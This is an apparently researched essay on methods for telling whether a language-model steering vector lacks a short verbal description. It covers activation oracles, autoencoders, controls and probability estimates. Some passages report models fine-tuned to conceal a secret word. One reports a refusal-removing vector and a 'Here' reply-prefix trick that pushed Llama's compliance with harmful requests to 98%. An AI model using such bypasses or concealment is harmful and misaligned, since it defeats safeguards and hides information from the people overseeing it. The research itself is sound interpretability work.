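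Parts of a vector can also work against each other. Some of the vectors in the paper contained a part that opposed the intended effect, and removing it strengthened the effect in some settings. A vector might therefore seem to do almost nothing, and leave a verbalizer with little to describe, even though it contains two strong parts that are easy to name.

### When a list counts as a description

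A list of effects is an adequate description of a mixed vector if a reader can use it to predict or reproduce the vector's behaviour on new prompts. The list may need to include conditions and rough strengths. "More formal about work, more playful about hobbies" is a good description of a prompt-dependent vector because it covers new prompts on those subjects. A list with one entry for each prompt already tested would not help the reader predict the vector's effect on a new prompt.

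To some extent, splitting a vector only changes the question from whether it has a description to how long that description is, because a long enough list can describe anything. If activations have 4,000 numbers, any vector, even a random one, is a sum of at most 4,000 suitably chosen directions. If each direction had a name, every vector could be described by a list of names.

Whether a vector is ineffable depends on how long the description may be, and some vectors need much longer descriptions than others. If a vector consists of ten equal parts at right angles, a list of five of them has a cosine of only 0.71 with it. If two of the ten parts make up 90% of its squared length, a list of just those two has a cosine of 0.95. A researcher can add one item at a time and measure how much of the steered behaviour the list reproduces. If a few items reproduce most of it, the vector is mixed but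 describable. If even the longest allowed list reproduces little of it, the vector may be ineffable at that length, or the researcher may have split it badly.

A list of effects can also be right about each part of a vector but wrong about the whole, because a model's response to the whole vector isn't simply the sum of its responses to the parts. For example, one part might make the model answer in German, another might shorten its sentences and a third might make it apologise, but adding all three might make it write poetry.

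## When a description is right but too coarse

A description can be true of a vector's effect and still leave out most of it. Suppose a vector makes a model answer every question in the style of a legal contract, with numbered clauses, defined terms and "shall" in place of "must". A verbalizer describes it as "formal tone". Prompting the model with those words would produce stiff, polite prose instead of a contract. A researcher might then conclude that the effect has no good description, although "the style of a legal contract" is one.

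### Coarse, vague and wrong descriptions

A coarse description is true of its target but equally true of other targets. "Formal tone" fits a vector for contracts, but it also fits vectors for technical standards, diplomatic letters and royal proclamations. Whether this matters depends on which vectors a researcher needs to tell apart. If the researcher only has to tell the contract vector from one for sarcasm, "formal tone" is good enough.

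| Description of the contract vector | Verdict | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Affects how the model expresses itself" | Vague | No reply could show it to be false. |
| "Formal tone" | True but coarse | Slang would refute it, but a diplomatic letter fits it too. |
| "The style of a legal contract" | True and specific | Few other styles fit it. |
| "Formal tone, with Latin quotations" | Partly wrong | The replies contain no Latin. |

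Many real examples come from sparse autoencoder features, because researchers have labelled many of them and can check each label against the texts that activate the feature. *SAGE* (2025) examined a Qwen3-4B feature labelled "English negative contractions using 'n't'". The feature responded to "can't" but not at all to "won't" or "don't". The label is true if it means the feature responds only to negative contractions, but false if it means the feature responds to all of them. "Formal tone" is ambiguous in the same way, because all the replies produced with the contract vector are formal, but most formal replies look nothing like a contract.

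In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) score the two meanings separately. Purity is high if the texts that most strongly activate a feature fit its label. To measure clarity, they have a language model write new texts that fit the label, then check whether these activate the feature more strongly than ordinary texts do. One feature responded to the idiom "under one's belt", but its label was just "belt". Purity was high because the texts that activated it mentioned belts, but clarity was low because new texts about belts mostly failed to activate it.

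High purity with low clarity is therefore a sign of a coarse label, though not every coarse label produces this pattern. Another label in the same study was so broad that its purity was also low, probably because many ordinary texts fitted it without activating the feature.

### A matching test

A researcher can measure how coarse a description is by testing whether a judge can match it to the right vector's outputs. The researcher steers the model with the contract vector and with several near neighbours, using the same prompts each time. The judge reads one description and all the sets of replies, then picks the set it describes. If the description fits m of the sets equally well, the judge will be right about 1/m of the time.

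| Description | Alternatives: sarcasm, pirate talk, rhyme | Alternatives: technical standard, diplomatic letter, royal proclamation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Formal tone" | 100% | 25% |
| "Formal, with numbered clauses" | 100% | 50% |
| "The style of a legal contract" | 100% | 100% |

A real judge won't guess evenly among the four styles. If it rates contracts as more formal than the other three, "formal tone" could score well above 25% without being any more specific. The researcher can correct for this by having the verbalizer describe all four vectors, testing every description, and averaging the scores. If the verbalizer calls all four "formal tone", the judge can't tell which vector a description came from, and the average score will be 25% regardless of the judge's bias.

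Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind on autoencoder features in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. They generated 12 short texts while amplifying the labelled feature and 12 for each of two other features. They adjusted the strengths so that all three features changed the model's next-token predictions by similar amounts. A judge then used the label to pick the labelled feature's set. For features of Gemma-2-2B's activations, the judge was right 49.2% of the time with labels based on the texts that activate the feature and 56.5% with labels based on the words the feature promotes, compared with 33.3% by chance. The other two features were chosen at random, so even a coarse label should usually have passed. A failure is therefore more likely to mean that the label is wrong about the feature's effect, or that the feature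 has little effect, than that the label is too coarse.

Broad descriptions can look better than narrow ones when a test's wrong options are easy to rule out. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026), a language model sorted features into groups and described each group. A second model then used a description to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to the group. It was right 80.8% of the time when groups averaged four features and 93.4% when they averaged 26. But the other nine features were ones the sorting had left out of every group, often because they seemed irrelevant, so a broad description was enough to exclude them. On arithmetic prompts, where earlier work had established a finer internal structure, Patel and colleagues found the labels too coarse to capture it.

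Distinguishing a feature from its near neighbours is a harder test of a description. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) found five features about coffee in one autoencoder and chose ten words to match each label. For "references to cafes and coffee culture", these included "WiFi" and "Coffeehouse playlist". All five features responded to all the word lists, and none responded clearly more strongly to its own. The labels didn't help tell the features apart, but the features may also have been near duplicates, in which case a finer label wouldn't have helped. Before concluding that a description is too coarse, a researcher should therefore check that the neighbouring features behave differently.

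*SAEExplainer* (2026) offers a quick way to find suspicious descriptions by comparing how similar two features are with how similar their descriptions are. Very different features shouldn't get nearly the same description. For such pairs, labels from Neuronpedia, a public collection, tended to be broader than *SAEExplainer*'s. With steering vectors, this comparison could only be a first screen, because geometrically different vectors can have the same effect.

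Asking a judge how similar a description is to the right answer is a poor way to detect coarseness. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) instructs its judge to give "mentions of jazz musicians and concerts" a 4 out of 5 when the right answer is "references to music", and to choose 5 when unsure between 4 and 5. In this example the description is narrower than the right answer, but a judge with these instructions would probably also be lenient about one that is too broad, such as "formal tone" for the contract vector.

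### A ladder of descriptions

The matching test shows whether a description picks out the right vector, but not how much of the effect it conveys. To measure that, a researcher can write increasingly detailed descriptions, use each as a prompt, and plot its plug-in score against its length. Suppose a judge rates how much replies resemble a contract, from 1 to 10. The unsteered model averages 1.0 and the steered model 9.0. Prompting with "formal tone" raises the average to 3.4, which is 2.4 of the 8 points that steering adds, so this description reproduces 30% of the effect.

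| Description | Words | Rating | Share of the effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Formal tone" | 2 | 3.4 | 30% |
| + "like a legal document" | 6 | 5.8 | 60% |
| + "with numbered clauses and defined terms" | 12 | 7.4 | 80% |
| + "using 'shall' for every obligation" | 17 | 7.8 | 85% |

The steep rise indicates that "formal tone" scored badly because it was coarse. If the added details had made no difference, we would need another explanation, such as the model being unable to follow the instructions.

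The result depends on what the judge rates. If the judge rated only formality, "formal tone" might score 100%. The more specific descriptions on the ladder would then score no higher, and the test wouldn't show that "formal tone" is too coarse. With an unknown vector, the researcher doesn't yet know to rate resemblance to a contract, so it would be safer to have the judge compare the prompted replies directly with the steered ones.

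A ladder can also exaggerate how long a description has to be. "The style of a legal contract" is six words long, but it might do as well as the 12-word description, because a reader who knows what contracts look like can fill in the clauses and defined terms.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did something similar for natural language autoencoders (NLAs), though with only two lengths. Their NLAs write descriptions of up to about 500 tokens. Compressing these to two or three sentences substantially reduced the fraction of variance explained, as they expected, since compression removes information. A steering vector may not need such a long description, because an ordinary activation carries information about the topic, the genre, the grammar of the current sentence and the likely next word, whereas the contract vector changes only the style.

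### Why verbalizers give coarse descriptions

A verbalizer's descriptions are most often wrong in their details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sorted the claims made by the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 by specificity. They found that the text supported claims about its theme, such as that it concerned records of Korea's Joseon dynasty, more often than claims about named people or quotations. They therefore recommend reading the descriptions for themes.

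That advice is sensible, but following it can produce coarse descriptions. Suppose an NLA describes the contract vector as "formal institutional text, clause 14 of a lease". The lease is a confabulation, so a cautious researcher might discard it and keep only the theme, losing the best clue to the vector's effect.

Activation oracles are also often unspecific. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested the publicly released oracle for Qwen3-32B in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, an earlier version of *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*. They questioned it at 77 points in 33 of the model's attempts at problems in subjects such as geometry, physics and logic. A judge model classed 49.4% of the answers as vague or generic. With only 77 answers, the true rate could be from about 38% to 61%. The category also combines answers that nobody could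 refute with answers that were roughly right but too general, so we don't know how many were coarse in the sense used here.

The oracle did better when it could choose from a list. Given four possible kinds of change in the model's reasoning, it picked the right one 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model that was given only the text at that point. The test had only 15 questions, so the difference is about three answers, but Torrielli and colleagues found the same pattern in their much larger test with secret words.

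A description may be too coarse because of surface form competition, in which different wordings of the same answer compete for probability. Suppose an oracle would describe the contract vector as "formal" 25% of the time, and as "legalese", "contractual", "legal language" or "like a contract" 15% of the time each. It gives a legal description 60% of the time, yet its most common answer is "formal". Asking repeatedly and taking the most frequent wording would make "formal" an even more likely result. A researcher should first group the answers that mean the same thing.

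Better training can make oracles more specific, but this exposes more of their mistakes. The training changes in *Building Better Activation Oracles* raised the oracle's score for concrete answers from 0.076 to 0.205, where 0 is chance. Hallucinations became more frequent at first. The paper attributes this to the oracle making more specific claims, which a judge can catch more easily when they are false. So a verbalizer that makes few false claims may only be giving coarse descriptions, as happened when Bazzani and Mossing penalised their NLA for inaccuracy.

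### Labels for activity and labels for effect

Adding detail to a label sometimes doesn't help, because the label describes the text on which a feature or vector is active, not the effect of steering with it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that was active on text about business and competition, but made the model talk more about war when they amplified it. The two observations together suggest that the feature represents expressions such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which a label based on only one of them would miss.

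One study compared the activity label and the effect label of each of 100 features. The two labels were similar for 41% of the features. The effect label was more general for 23%. For another 23%, the labels described different aspects that could be combined, and for the remaining 13% they had no clear relation. The study included only labels that had passed tests of both activity and effect, so disagreement is probably more common among features in general.

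FADE measures whether a label fits the effect by amplifying the feature at several strengths and rating how often the concept appears in the output. If R₀ is the share of outputs that contain the concept with the feature switched off, and R is the highest share at any strength, then

faithfulness = (R − R₀) / (1 − R₀)

or zero if amplification doesn't help. For example, an increase from 10% to 25% gives 0.17. That happens to be the average for one set of autoencoder labels, which scored 0.57 for clarity and 0.69 for purity. Better labelling hardly changed it. When Puri and colleagues replaced a small labelling model, Llama-3.2-3B, with GPT-4o, clarity rose from 0.51 to 0.61 but faithfulness only from 0.15 to 0.17. Labels based on the words a feature promotes did better, at 0.29 compared with 0.21 for labels based on activating texts, though their clarity was much lower. Even a perfect label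 would score badly if the feature had little effect on the output, so the low scores aren't entirely the labels' fault.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that researchers should steer at many strengths, in both directions, before settling on a label. One feature of Gemma-2-2B had a label about the model disclaiming human feelings and comparing itself with humans. Steering away from the feature lowered the share of replies with a disclaimer from 97.2% to 61.1% and raised the share written in a collective "we" voice from 5.6% to 100%, while the text remained fluent and varied. The label seems incomplete rather than wrong, because it predicts the drop in disclaimers but not the shift to "we".

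The label of a similar feature in Qwen3-1.7B was a worse guide to the effect of steering. Steering towards the feature should have increased disclaimers, but they fell from 87.5% of replies to 34.4%, and the model began writing about contemplation instead. Only 12 of the 96 replies were free of heavy repetition, so the change is partly due to the model's output breaking down. Two labelling models that saw only steered replies to various prompts both described the feature as contemplation "applied indiscriminately to any topic". No label from unsteered text had mentioned that the feature could apply to recipes and car engines. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 features of this model and found no other convincing case, but the steering strengths that changed the model's style also made it repetitive, so they don't estimate how common such labels are.

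Trained verbalizers may also tend to describe activity, since they learn from activations on ordinary text. An NLA might describe the contract vector as "rental agreements" because such texts produce similar activations, even if steering with the vector turns a soup recipe into numbered clauses. Adding details about rent and deposits would make that description worse.

### Ineffable or merely long

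If every added detail raises the score but the ladder never reaches the required accuracy, the rest of the effect might be ineffable, or the description might just need to be longer. Two made-up ladders both start with gains of 40 and 20 percentage points. In the first, each detail adds half as much as the one before. In the second, the nth detail adds 40/n points until the score reaches 100%.

| Number of details | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
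| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gains that halve | 40% | 60% | 70% | 75% | 78% | 79% | 79% |
| Gains of 40/n points | 40% | 60% | 73% | 83% | 91% | 98% | 100% |

If the required accuracy is 90%, the second ladder reaches it with five details, while the first never rises above 80%. After three details they differ by only three points, which could easily be noise. A researcher who stopped there couldn't tell whether the description needed two more details or the vector had no adequate description.

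Even a real ceiling applies only to the details someone thought to add and to a particular reader. FADE provides some evidence that descriptions are often coarse because of the model that wrote them, rather than because the features are hard to describe. For a fixed set of features, clarity ranged from 0.39 with the weakest labelling model to 0.61 with GPT-4o. Changing the features had a smaller effect. Clarity fell from 0.57 to 0.46 when Puri and colleagues used an autoencoder with 65,000 features instead of 16,000, which divides concepts more finely.

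Any effect can be described if the description has no length limit, so it is more useful to ask how quickly the description has to grow. A long description is still informative if each new detail also improves the score on new prompts. But if each detail corrects the reply to only one prompt, that is better evidence that the effect cannot be described at any practical length.

People can distinguish shades of colour more finely than they can name them. By common estimates, they can tell apart a million or more shades side by side, but English has only about eleven basic colour words. "Green" is therefore a coarse description, and even "dark, slightly greyish green" covers a great many shades. Yet picking out one shade in a million takes only about 20 bits of information, since 2²⁰ is just over a million, and a paint catalogue does it with a short code. The code works only for readers who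 have the catalogue, and a few everyday words can't replace it. Learning the codes might not help a reader without the catalogue much, because people often can't later recognise a shade that they could distinguish side by side.

The name of a well-known text can identify a writing style, much as a catalogue code identifies an item. "In the style of the King James Bible" tells a reader who knows that translation far more than a long list of its habits would. A series of descriptions that adds only adjectives might stop improving well before it reaches the required accuracy, while one such reference could exceed it. Researchers should therefore try these references before concluding that the rest of an effect can't be described.

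The comparison with colour is limited, because three numbers specify any colour but an activation may have 4,000. For a random direction, recording only the sign of each number takes 4,000 bits and typically gives a vector with a cosine of about 0.8 to the original. Each token from a vocabulary of 32,000 can encode at most 15 bits, so even a perfect code would need about 267 tokens to record those signs, and ordinary English would need many more. Most useful steering vectors are far from random and probably need much less, but some may not have a short description.

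## Which controls separate the readings

A researcher who suspects that a vector has no short description needs to control for all the more ordinary explanations, because any single control does not rule out several of them. The design below combines ten controls and assumes that the researcher has already chosen the length limit, reader and pass mark, and that a verbalizer's descriptions of the vector have failed plug-in evaluation.

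### Checking the vector and the test

The researcher first has to confirm that the vector steers at all, by steering the model on new prompts and mixing the replies with others from random vectors of the same length. A judge sees a few labelled examples and then tries to pick out the replies from the vector under test. If the vector has no stable effect, the judge will do no better than chance, while every other reading predicts success. The main confound is damaged text. A judge might recognise a vector only because it makes the model repeat itself, so the judge should also rate coherence.

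The next control uses matched vectors, whose effects the researcher already knows how to describe. The researcher builds them with the same method as the vector under test, adds them at the same layer and scales them to the same norm. *Steering Awareness* (2025) scales vectors this way to compare several methods of building them, so that differences in the results come from the vectors' directions and not their lengths. Vectors of equal length can still have effects of very different sizes, so it's best to build extra ones and keep those that change the model's next-token probabilities about as much as the vector under test.

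The researcher can check the test by running it on matched vectors with their known descriptions. If "Answer in German" fails for the German vector, the problem is in the test or in the model that has to follow the prompt. The researcher can also have the verbalizer describe the matched vectors to measure how often it fails on vectors that do have descriptions.

This rate can vary a lot even among well-matched vectors. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* built 500 concept vectors with one method and injected them all at the same layer and strength. Gemma-3-27B detected about 66% of injections for the 242 easier concepts but only 9% for the other 258. A researcher who tested only five matched vectors could therefore get almost any failure rate by chance.

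Collecting more descriptions of the same few vectors doesn't help much. Blasi Núñez and colleagues gave NLAs the difference between two models' activations at tokens before the user's prompt, where the difference is the same for every prompt. The NLA tended to name a given secret word either almost always or almost never.

Random vectors show what the verbalizer writes when there is nothing to find, though they are less reliable at high strengths, where they may have effects of their own. A stricter control is to shuffle the original texts between the two sets, take the difference of means again and scale it to the right norm. The new vector comes from the same texts but no longer reflects the intended contrast. Researchers can also shuffle the descriptions and score each one against the wrong vector. If a description fits other vectors equally well, it probably reflects what the verbalizer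 tends to write for any vector. In Blasi Núñez and colleagues' experiment, most of the secret words came up mainly for the right model, but "book" and, to a lesser extent, "song" came up for all the models, so the high scores for those two words mean little.

It also helps to include trials with no vector, to measure how often the model reports an injected thought when there is none. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a version of Gemma without chat training reported an injected thought in about 40% of trials with a vector and 42.3% of trials without one, so its reports are not evidence that it detected the vector.

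### Checking that the verbalizer uses the vector

A verbalizer can write a plausible description without reading the vector. Researchers can check for this by asking the same question with the activation removed. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* did this with topics that Qwen3 tends to censor. On Tiananmen Square, the oracle reported censorship in two of three attempts with the activations and in all three without them. Three attempts are too few to compare the two conditions, but they show that the oracle could answer from what it learned in training.

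Removing the activation also gives the verbalizer a kind of input that was absent from its training, so replacing the activation is a cleaner control. If the researcher added the vector while the model was processing a text, the obvious replacement is the activation from the same text without the vector.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* includes a similar test, which gives the oracle the same tokens from different contexts and checks whether its answers change. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* ran a test of this kind in which the target model's context contained either a complete or an incomplete logic puzzle. In 53 of 54 cases, the oracle gave the same verdict for both contexts on whether information was missing.

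A researcher can also compare the verbalizer with a model that has only the text, but the same model needs to read both the text and the verbalizer's descriptions. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to work out facts such as a writer's native language, either from a document or from NLA descriptions of Qwen's activations on it. Qwen did better with the descriptions for almost all of 32 wordings of the question, so they gave it something it couldn't get from the text. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone. If Bazzani and Mossing had used Opus for the text and Qwen for the descriptions, the descriptions might have seemed useless.

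Reconstruction scores need a text-only baseline too. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of each text, and it reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for an NLA that read activations from 12 positions.

The next control is to vary the steering strength and the layer. If the verbalizer succeeds at another setting, the earlier failure came from the input. The matched vectors need the same sweep, because trying many settings makes a lucky success more likely for any vector.

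A study also needs to measure the behaviour at every steering strength. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes a sweep with a pirate vector. At strength 0.15, the oracle mentioned adventure and the sea, but a language model that read the steered text detected no change. At 0.5 the text was full of pirate talk, and at 1.0 the model only repeated the digit 4 and the oracle returned nothing. The oracle's answers at 0.15 correctly described the vector but not the target's behaviour, which had not yet visibly changed.

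### Looking for a description by other routes

Splitting the prompts is easier than splitting the vector, so it makes sense to try it first. The researcher groups the prompts by how steering changes the replies, describes the change for each group, and tests the descriptions on new prompts. If the descriptions fail, the researcher can split the vector and test a list of the parts' effects. If the vector is mixed, the list should pass even though every one-phrase description failed, but it has to work on new prompts.

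Verbalizers can miss one of two effects even when both are easy to name. Blasi Núñez and colleagues studied models that had learned a secret word and learned to conceal it. At token positions where the NLAs often named the word, they tended not to mention the concealment, and vice versa. The researchers suggest that one concept may crowd out the other because the descriptions are short.

If a description fails because it is too coarse, adding detail step by step should raise its score until it passes. Longer prompts can change a model's replies regardless of their content, so this test needs a control that adds irrelevant details of the same length.

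A second verbalizer is useful only if it tends to fail on different vectors from the first. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training can make an oracle fail on one particular word. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to give hints about a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it. They trained one oracle on activations from the original model and others on activations from the copies. Oracles trained on the copy that hid a given word read that word worse than the other oracles did. The table gives the results for copies trained only to hint.

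| Oracle trained on activations from | Names the secret word |
| --- | --- |
| The original model | 94% |
| A copy that hides a different word | 71% |
| A copy that hides the same word | 35% |

A simple classifier could usually identify the word from the failing oracles' own activations, so the information had reached them. Removing the fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23 of these oracles also made the right word more probable. When Bersia and Gaintseva trained models to hide both "leaf" and "moon", the "leaf" oracles gave "moon" a much higher probability than "leaf", and the "moon" oracles did the reverse. A researcher with only a "leaf" oracle would have seen it name other words but keep missing "leaf", as we would also expect if "leaf" were ineffable.

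Two verbalizers with similar training may share blind spots. A verbalizer from another model family would probably be more independent, but it may not work at all. In a test by Li and colleagues, trained verbalizers named the right currency from Llama's activations 79% of the time when the verbalizer was also Llama, but never when it was Ministral.

Using a different method on the same model is more practical. When Blasi Núñez and colleagues' auditing agent investigated a model that gave risky financial advice, its findings scored 4.73 out of 5 with an activation oracle and 2.93 with an NLA. For a model that gave bad medical advice, its findings scored higher with the NLA, at 2.80 compared with 2.00 for the oracle.

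An outside description requires no access to the activations. A person or a language model describes the difference between steered and unsteered replies to the same prompts, and the researcher tests that description on new prompts. If it passes, the target can be described, and the verbalizer failed to do so. If it fails, the effect may have been too subtle to notice in a few replies, so the outside describer should also try to describe the matched vectors.

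The most demanding control is a search for a readable prompt that reproduces the behaviour. Akar's search found one for the German vector, but failed searches are hard to interpret. Mishra and colleagues tried direct instructions, trained prefixes and GEPA (an automatic prompt optimiser), and none matched the steered activations.

Another experiment tested whether a simple trick could reproduce the effect of a vector that stops models from refusing harmful requests. By a crude keyword check, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 40% of requests without steering and 100% with it. Making its reply begin with "Here" raised compliance to 98%. On a Llama model specially trained to resist such attacks, steering still produced 91% compliance, but "Here" produced none. "Complies with harmful requests" describes the vector's effect on both models, so the failure of "Here" on the second is no evidence that the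 vector is ineffable.

When a model doesn't act on a correct description, the researcher needs a test that doesn't rely on prompting the model. For example, people can read the description and predict which of two replies came from the steered model. Researchers can also use an NLA's reconstructor, which turns text back into a vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description of Claude Opus 4.6 planning to rhyme with "rabbit" so that it mentioned a mouse. They converted both versions into activations and steered Opus with the difference. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the steering worked only about half the time. A researcher could rebuild a steering vector from its description in the same way and compare its effects with those of the original.

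### What each reading predicts

Each column of the table assumes that one reading is true and nothing else is wrong. "Unreadable" means the verbalizer received an input it couldn't read. "Either" means the reading makes no clear prediction. "Never" follows from the definition of an ineffable target, as long as the test scores descriptions correctly.

| Result | No effect | Mixed | Unreadable | Weak verbalizer | Coarse | Bad test | Ineffable |
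| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A judge can tell the steered replies from those with random vectors | Unlikely | Likely | Likely | Likely | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| Known descriptions of matched vectors pass | Likely | Likely | Likely | Likely | Likely | Either | Likely |
| The verbalizer's descriptions of matched vectors pass | Likely | Likely | Either | Either | Either | Either | Likely |
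| The description changes when a random vector replaces this one | Either | Likely | Unlikely | Either | Likely | Likely | Either |
| The description changes when the researcher withholds the activation | Either | Likely | Either | Either | Likely | Likely | Either |
| A description from another strength or layer passes | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely | Either | Unlikely | Unlikely | Never |
| A list of separate effects passes | Unlikely | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Either | Unlikely | Never |
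| A more detailed description passes | Unlikely | Either | Unlikely | Either | Likely | Unlikely | Never |
| A second verbalizer's description passes | Unlikely | Either | Either | Likely | Either | Unlikely | Never |
| An outside description passes | Unlikely | Either | Likely | Likely | Likely | Unlikely | Never |
| A search finds a readable prompt that passes | Unlikely | Either | Likely | Likely | Likely | Either | Never |

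Where one column has "Likely" and the next has "Never", the control separates the two explanations only if the description passes. An outside description that passes shows that the target isn't ineffable, but one that fails doesn't rule out a weak verbalizer, because the outside describer could have missed the same thing. No single control can reliably separate the following pairs, whether the description passes or fails.

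| Pair | Why one control isn't enough | What helps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ineffable or weak verbalizer | Every other describer may miss the same description. | Several describers that rarely fail on the same matched vectors |
| Ineffable or bad test | The test may work for the matched vectors and misjudge only this target. | A second test that doesn't rely on prompting |
| Ineffable or coarse | The ladder may stop before the description is long enough. | Ladders for matched vectors that need long descriptions |
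| Ineffable or mixed | The researcher may have split the vector badly. | Several ways of splitting it |
| Weak verbalizer or unreadable input | Other describers may succeed in both cases, and more training may fix both. | The same vector inside an ordinary activation |

Telling the last two readings apart matters less for ineffability, since the target may have a description under either. For example, Blasi Núñez and colleagues' extra training may have made activation differences familiar to the NLA, improved its general ability to name what it read, or both.

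### A numerical example

The effect of several failures on the probability of ineffability depends mainly on how often describable vectors would fail in the same way. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 5% of vectors like the one under test are ineffable, and that the verbalizer fails on 25% of matched vectors. If ineffable targets always fail, one failure raises the probability of ineffability to

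0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.25) ≈ 17%

Suppose a second verbalizer also fails on 25% of matched vectors. If its failures are independent of the first one's, both will fail on 6.25% (0.25 × 0.25) of describable vectors, and a failure by both raises the probability to about 46%. If the second verbalizer always fails on the same vectors as the first, its failure adds no evidence.

| Evidence | Describable vectors that would also fail | Probability of ineffability |
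| --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | – | 5% |
| One verbalizer fails | 25% | 17% |
| A second fails, and always fails on the same vectors | 25% | 17% |
| A second fails, and its failures partly overlap | 15% | 26% |
| A second fails, and its failures are independent | 6.25% | 46% |
| A prompt search that finds 60% of the descriptions both miss also fails | 2.5% | 68% |

The researcher can measure how often both verbalizers fail on the same vectors. Suppose each fails on 25 of 100 matched vectors. We would expect both to fail on about six of the same vectors if their failures are independent, and on the same 25 if they share every blind spot.

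The assumption that ineffable targets always fail has little effect on the result. If the test wrongly passed a description for one in ten ineffable targets, the probability that a target is ineffable after one failure would be 16% instead of 17%.

The failure rate is a bigger source of error. If a verbalizer fails on five of 20 matched vectors, its true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 49%. The probability after one failure would then range from 37% at the lowest failure rate to 10% at the highest.

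The calculation also treats every vector as either ineffable or describable, so the 25% must include failures from all the ordinary causes. If the vector under test is more likely to be mixed than the matched vectors are, 25% is too low and the case for ineffability is weaker than calculated.

### The order of the tests

The inquiry ends once a passing description also works on new prompts, so it makes sense to start with quick tests that have a good chance of finding one. If the tests succeed independently, running them in descending order of chance of success divided by time required minimizes the average total time. Suppose an outside description takes one hour and works 40% of the time, while a prompt search takes 50 hours and works 60% of the time. Starting with the outside description takes 1 + 0.6 × 50 = 31 hours on average, compared with 50 + 0.4 × 1 = 50.4 hours when starting with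 the search.

Two checks have to come before these attempts, because a vector with no effect or a broken test would make all of them pointless.

| Order | Control | Main cost | What it can settle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Compare steering with random vectors | A few hundred replies | If there's no stable effect, stop. |
| 2 | Plug in known descriptions of matched vectors | Replies for each vector | If they fail, fix the test first. |
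| 3 | Get an outside description | A few more model calls | A pass ends the inquiry. |
| 4 | Run the verbalizer on matched and random vectors, and without the activation | Many descriptions | This gives the failure rate. |
| 5 | Vary the strength and layer | The cost of step 4 for every setting | A pass ends the inquiry. |
| 6 | Split the prompts or the vector, then add detail | Replies and the researcher's time | A pass ends the inquiry. |
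| 7 | Try a second verbalizer | Little if a suitable one exists, otherwise training | A pass ends the inquiry, and a failure counts for more if the verbalizer is independent. |
| 8 | Search for a readable prompt | Possibly over 100,000 candidates | A pass ends the inquiry. |

Training a second verbalizer for a small model need not take much compute. Each of Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles took about 18 hours to train on one high-end graphics processor. A larger model would require much more compute, and the researcher also has to run the new verbalizer on the matched vectors.

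Someone who knows which vector is being tested may try harder to describe it, or give up on it sooner. So the researcher should mix it in with the matched vectors and hide which is which from everyone who writes or judges descriptions. All the vectors should also get the same number of attempts.

No published study seems to have combined these controls to test whether a vector is ineffable. The closest is Blasi Núñez and colleagues' study of fine-tuned models. It checked whether the NLAs' descriptions fitted other models equally well, compared several verbalizers, retrained two NLAs, and included an agent that could question the models but not see their activations. But all the secret words were easy to name, so the study couldn't have found an ineffable target. It also scored the descriptions by whether they identified the fine-tuning, and didn't test whether they reproduced the behaviour.

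### Are the matched vectors too easy?

The main objection to this design is that someone had to name each matched vector's effect before building the vector. The matched vectors may therefore be easier to describe than the vector under test, even when norm, layer and effect size are the same. For example, their effects may be more common in ordinary text or have one-word names. The verbalizer would then fail less often on the matched vectors than on describable vectors like the one under test.

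This objection is serious, and adding more matched vectors of the same kind wouldn't answer it. It would be better to grade the matched vectors by difficulty. They could range from single nouns, through styles and combinations of effects, to rules that take a paragraph to state. A researcher could invent a rule such as "mention a colour only when the question contains a number", train the model to follow it, and build a vector from the change. People would have a full description of the effect even though no existing word names it. Not every such rule will yield a vector that works, so these vectors also have to pass the steering check.

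With the same invented 5% starting point, the result depends heavily on which group the vector under test belongs to.

| Matched vectors | Verbalizer's failure rate | Probability of ineffability after one failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 25% | 17% |
| Medium | 50% | 10% |
| Hard | 70% | 7% |

It's harder to tell which group is the right comparison for an unknown vector. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* uses the logit lens to measure how strongly a concept vector promotes the concept's name, but this works only when the researcher knows the name. The paper also used the vector alone to predict how often Gemma would notice it, and these predictions explained 44% of the variation between concepts. A researcher could make a similar prediction for an unknown vector, but it would be less reliable if the vector is unlike those the prediction was based on. It would also predict only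 how often the model notices the vector, which is easier than describing it.

Researchers can also use an algorithm to find vectors in a model without labels, then try to describe them all by every available method. Those that eventually get a passing description can serve as matched vectors. The way they were found doesn't guarantee that they can be described, although the selection still favours vectors that were easier to describe.

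The researcher can also track scores as verbalizers improve. If the earlier verbalizers were too weak, the target vector's score should eventually start to rise, probably after the scores for easier vectors. If the target is ineffable, its score will stay below the pass mark even when the verbalizer can describe the hardest matched vectors. We can't tell these cases apart while the hard matched vectors are also below the pass mark.

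The curves have to cover a large range of training steps. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that FVE grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. If a description's score followed the same pattern and rose by 0.1 for every tenfold increase in steps, doubling the steps would add only 0.03, which a researcher could easily mistake for a flat line.

A flat curve can also mean that the activations lack the information. Bazzani and Mossing suspect this is the case for the question of whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer. With a steering vector, researchers can reduce this problem by reading activations at the layer where they add the vector.

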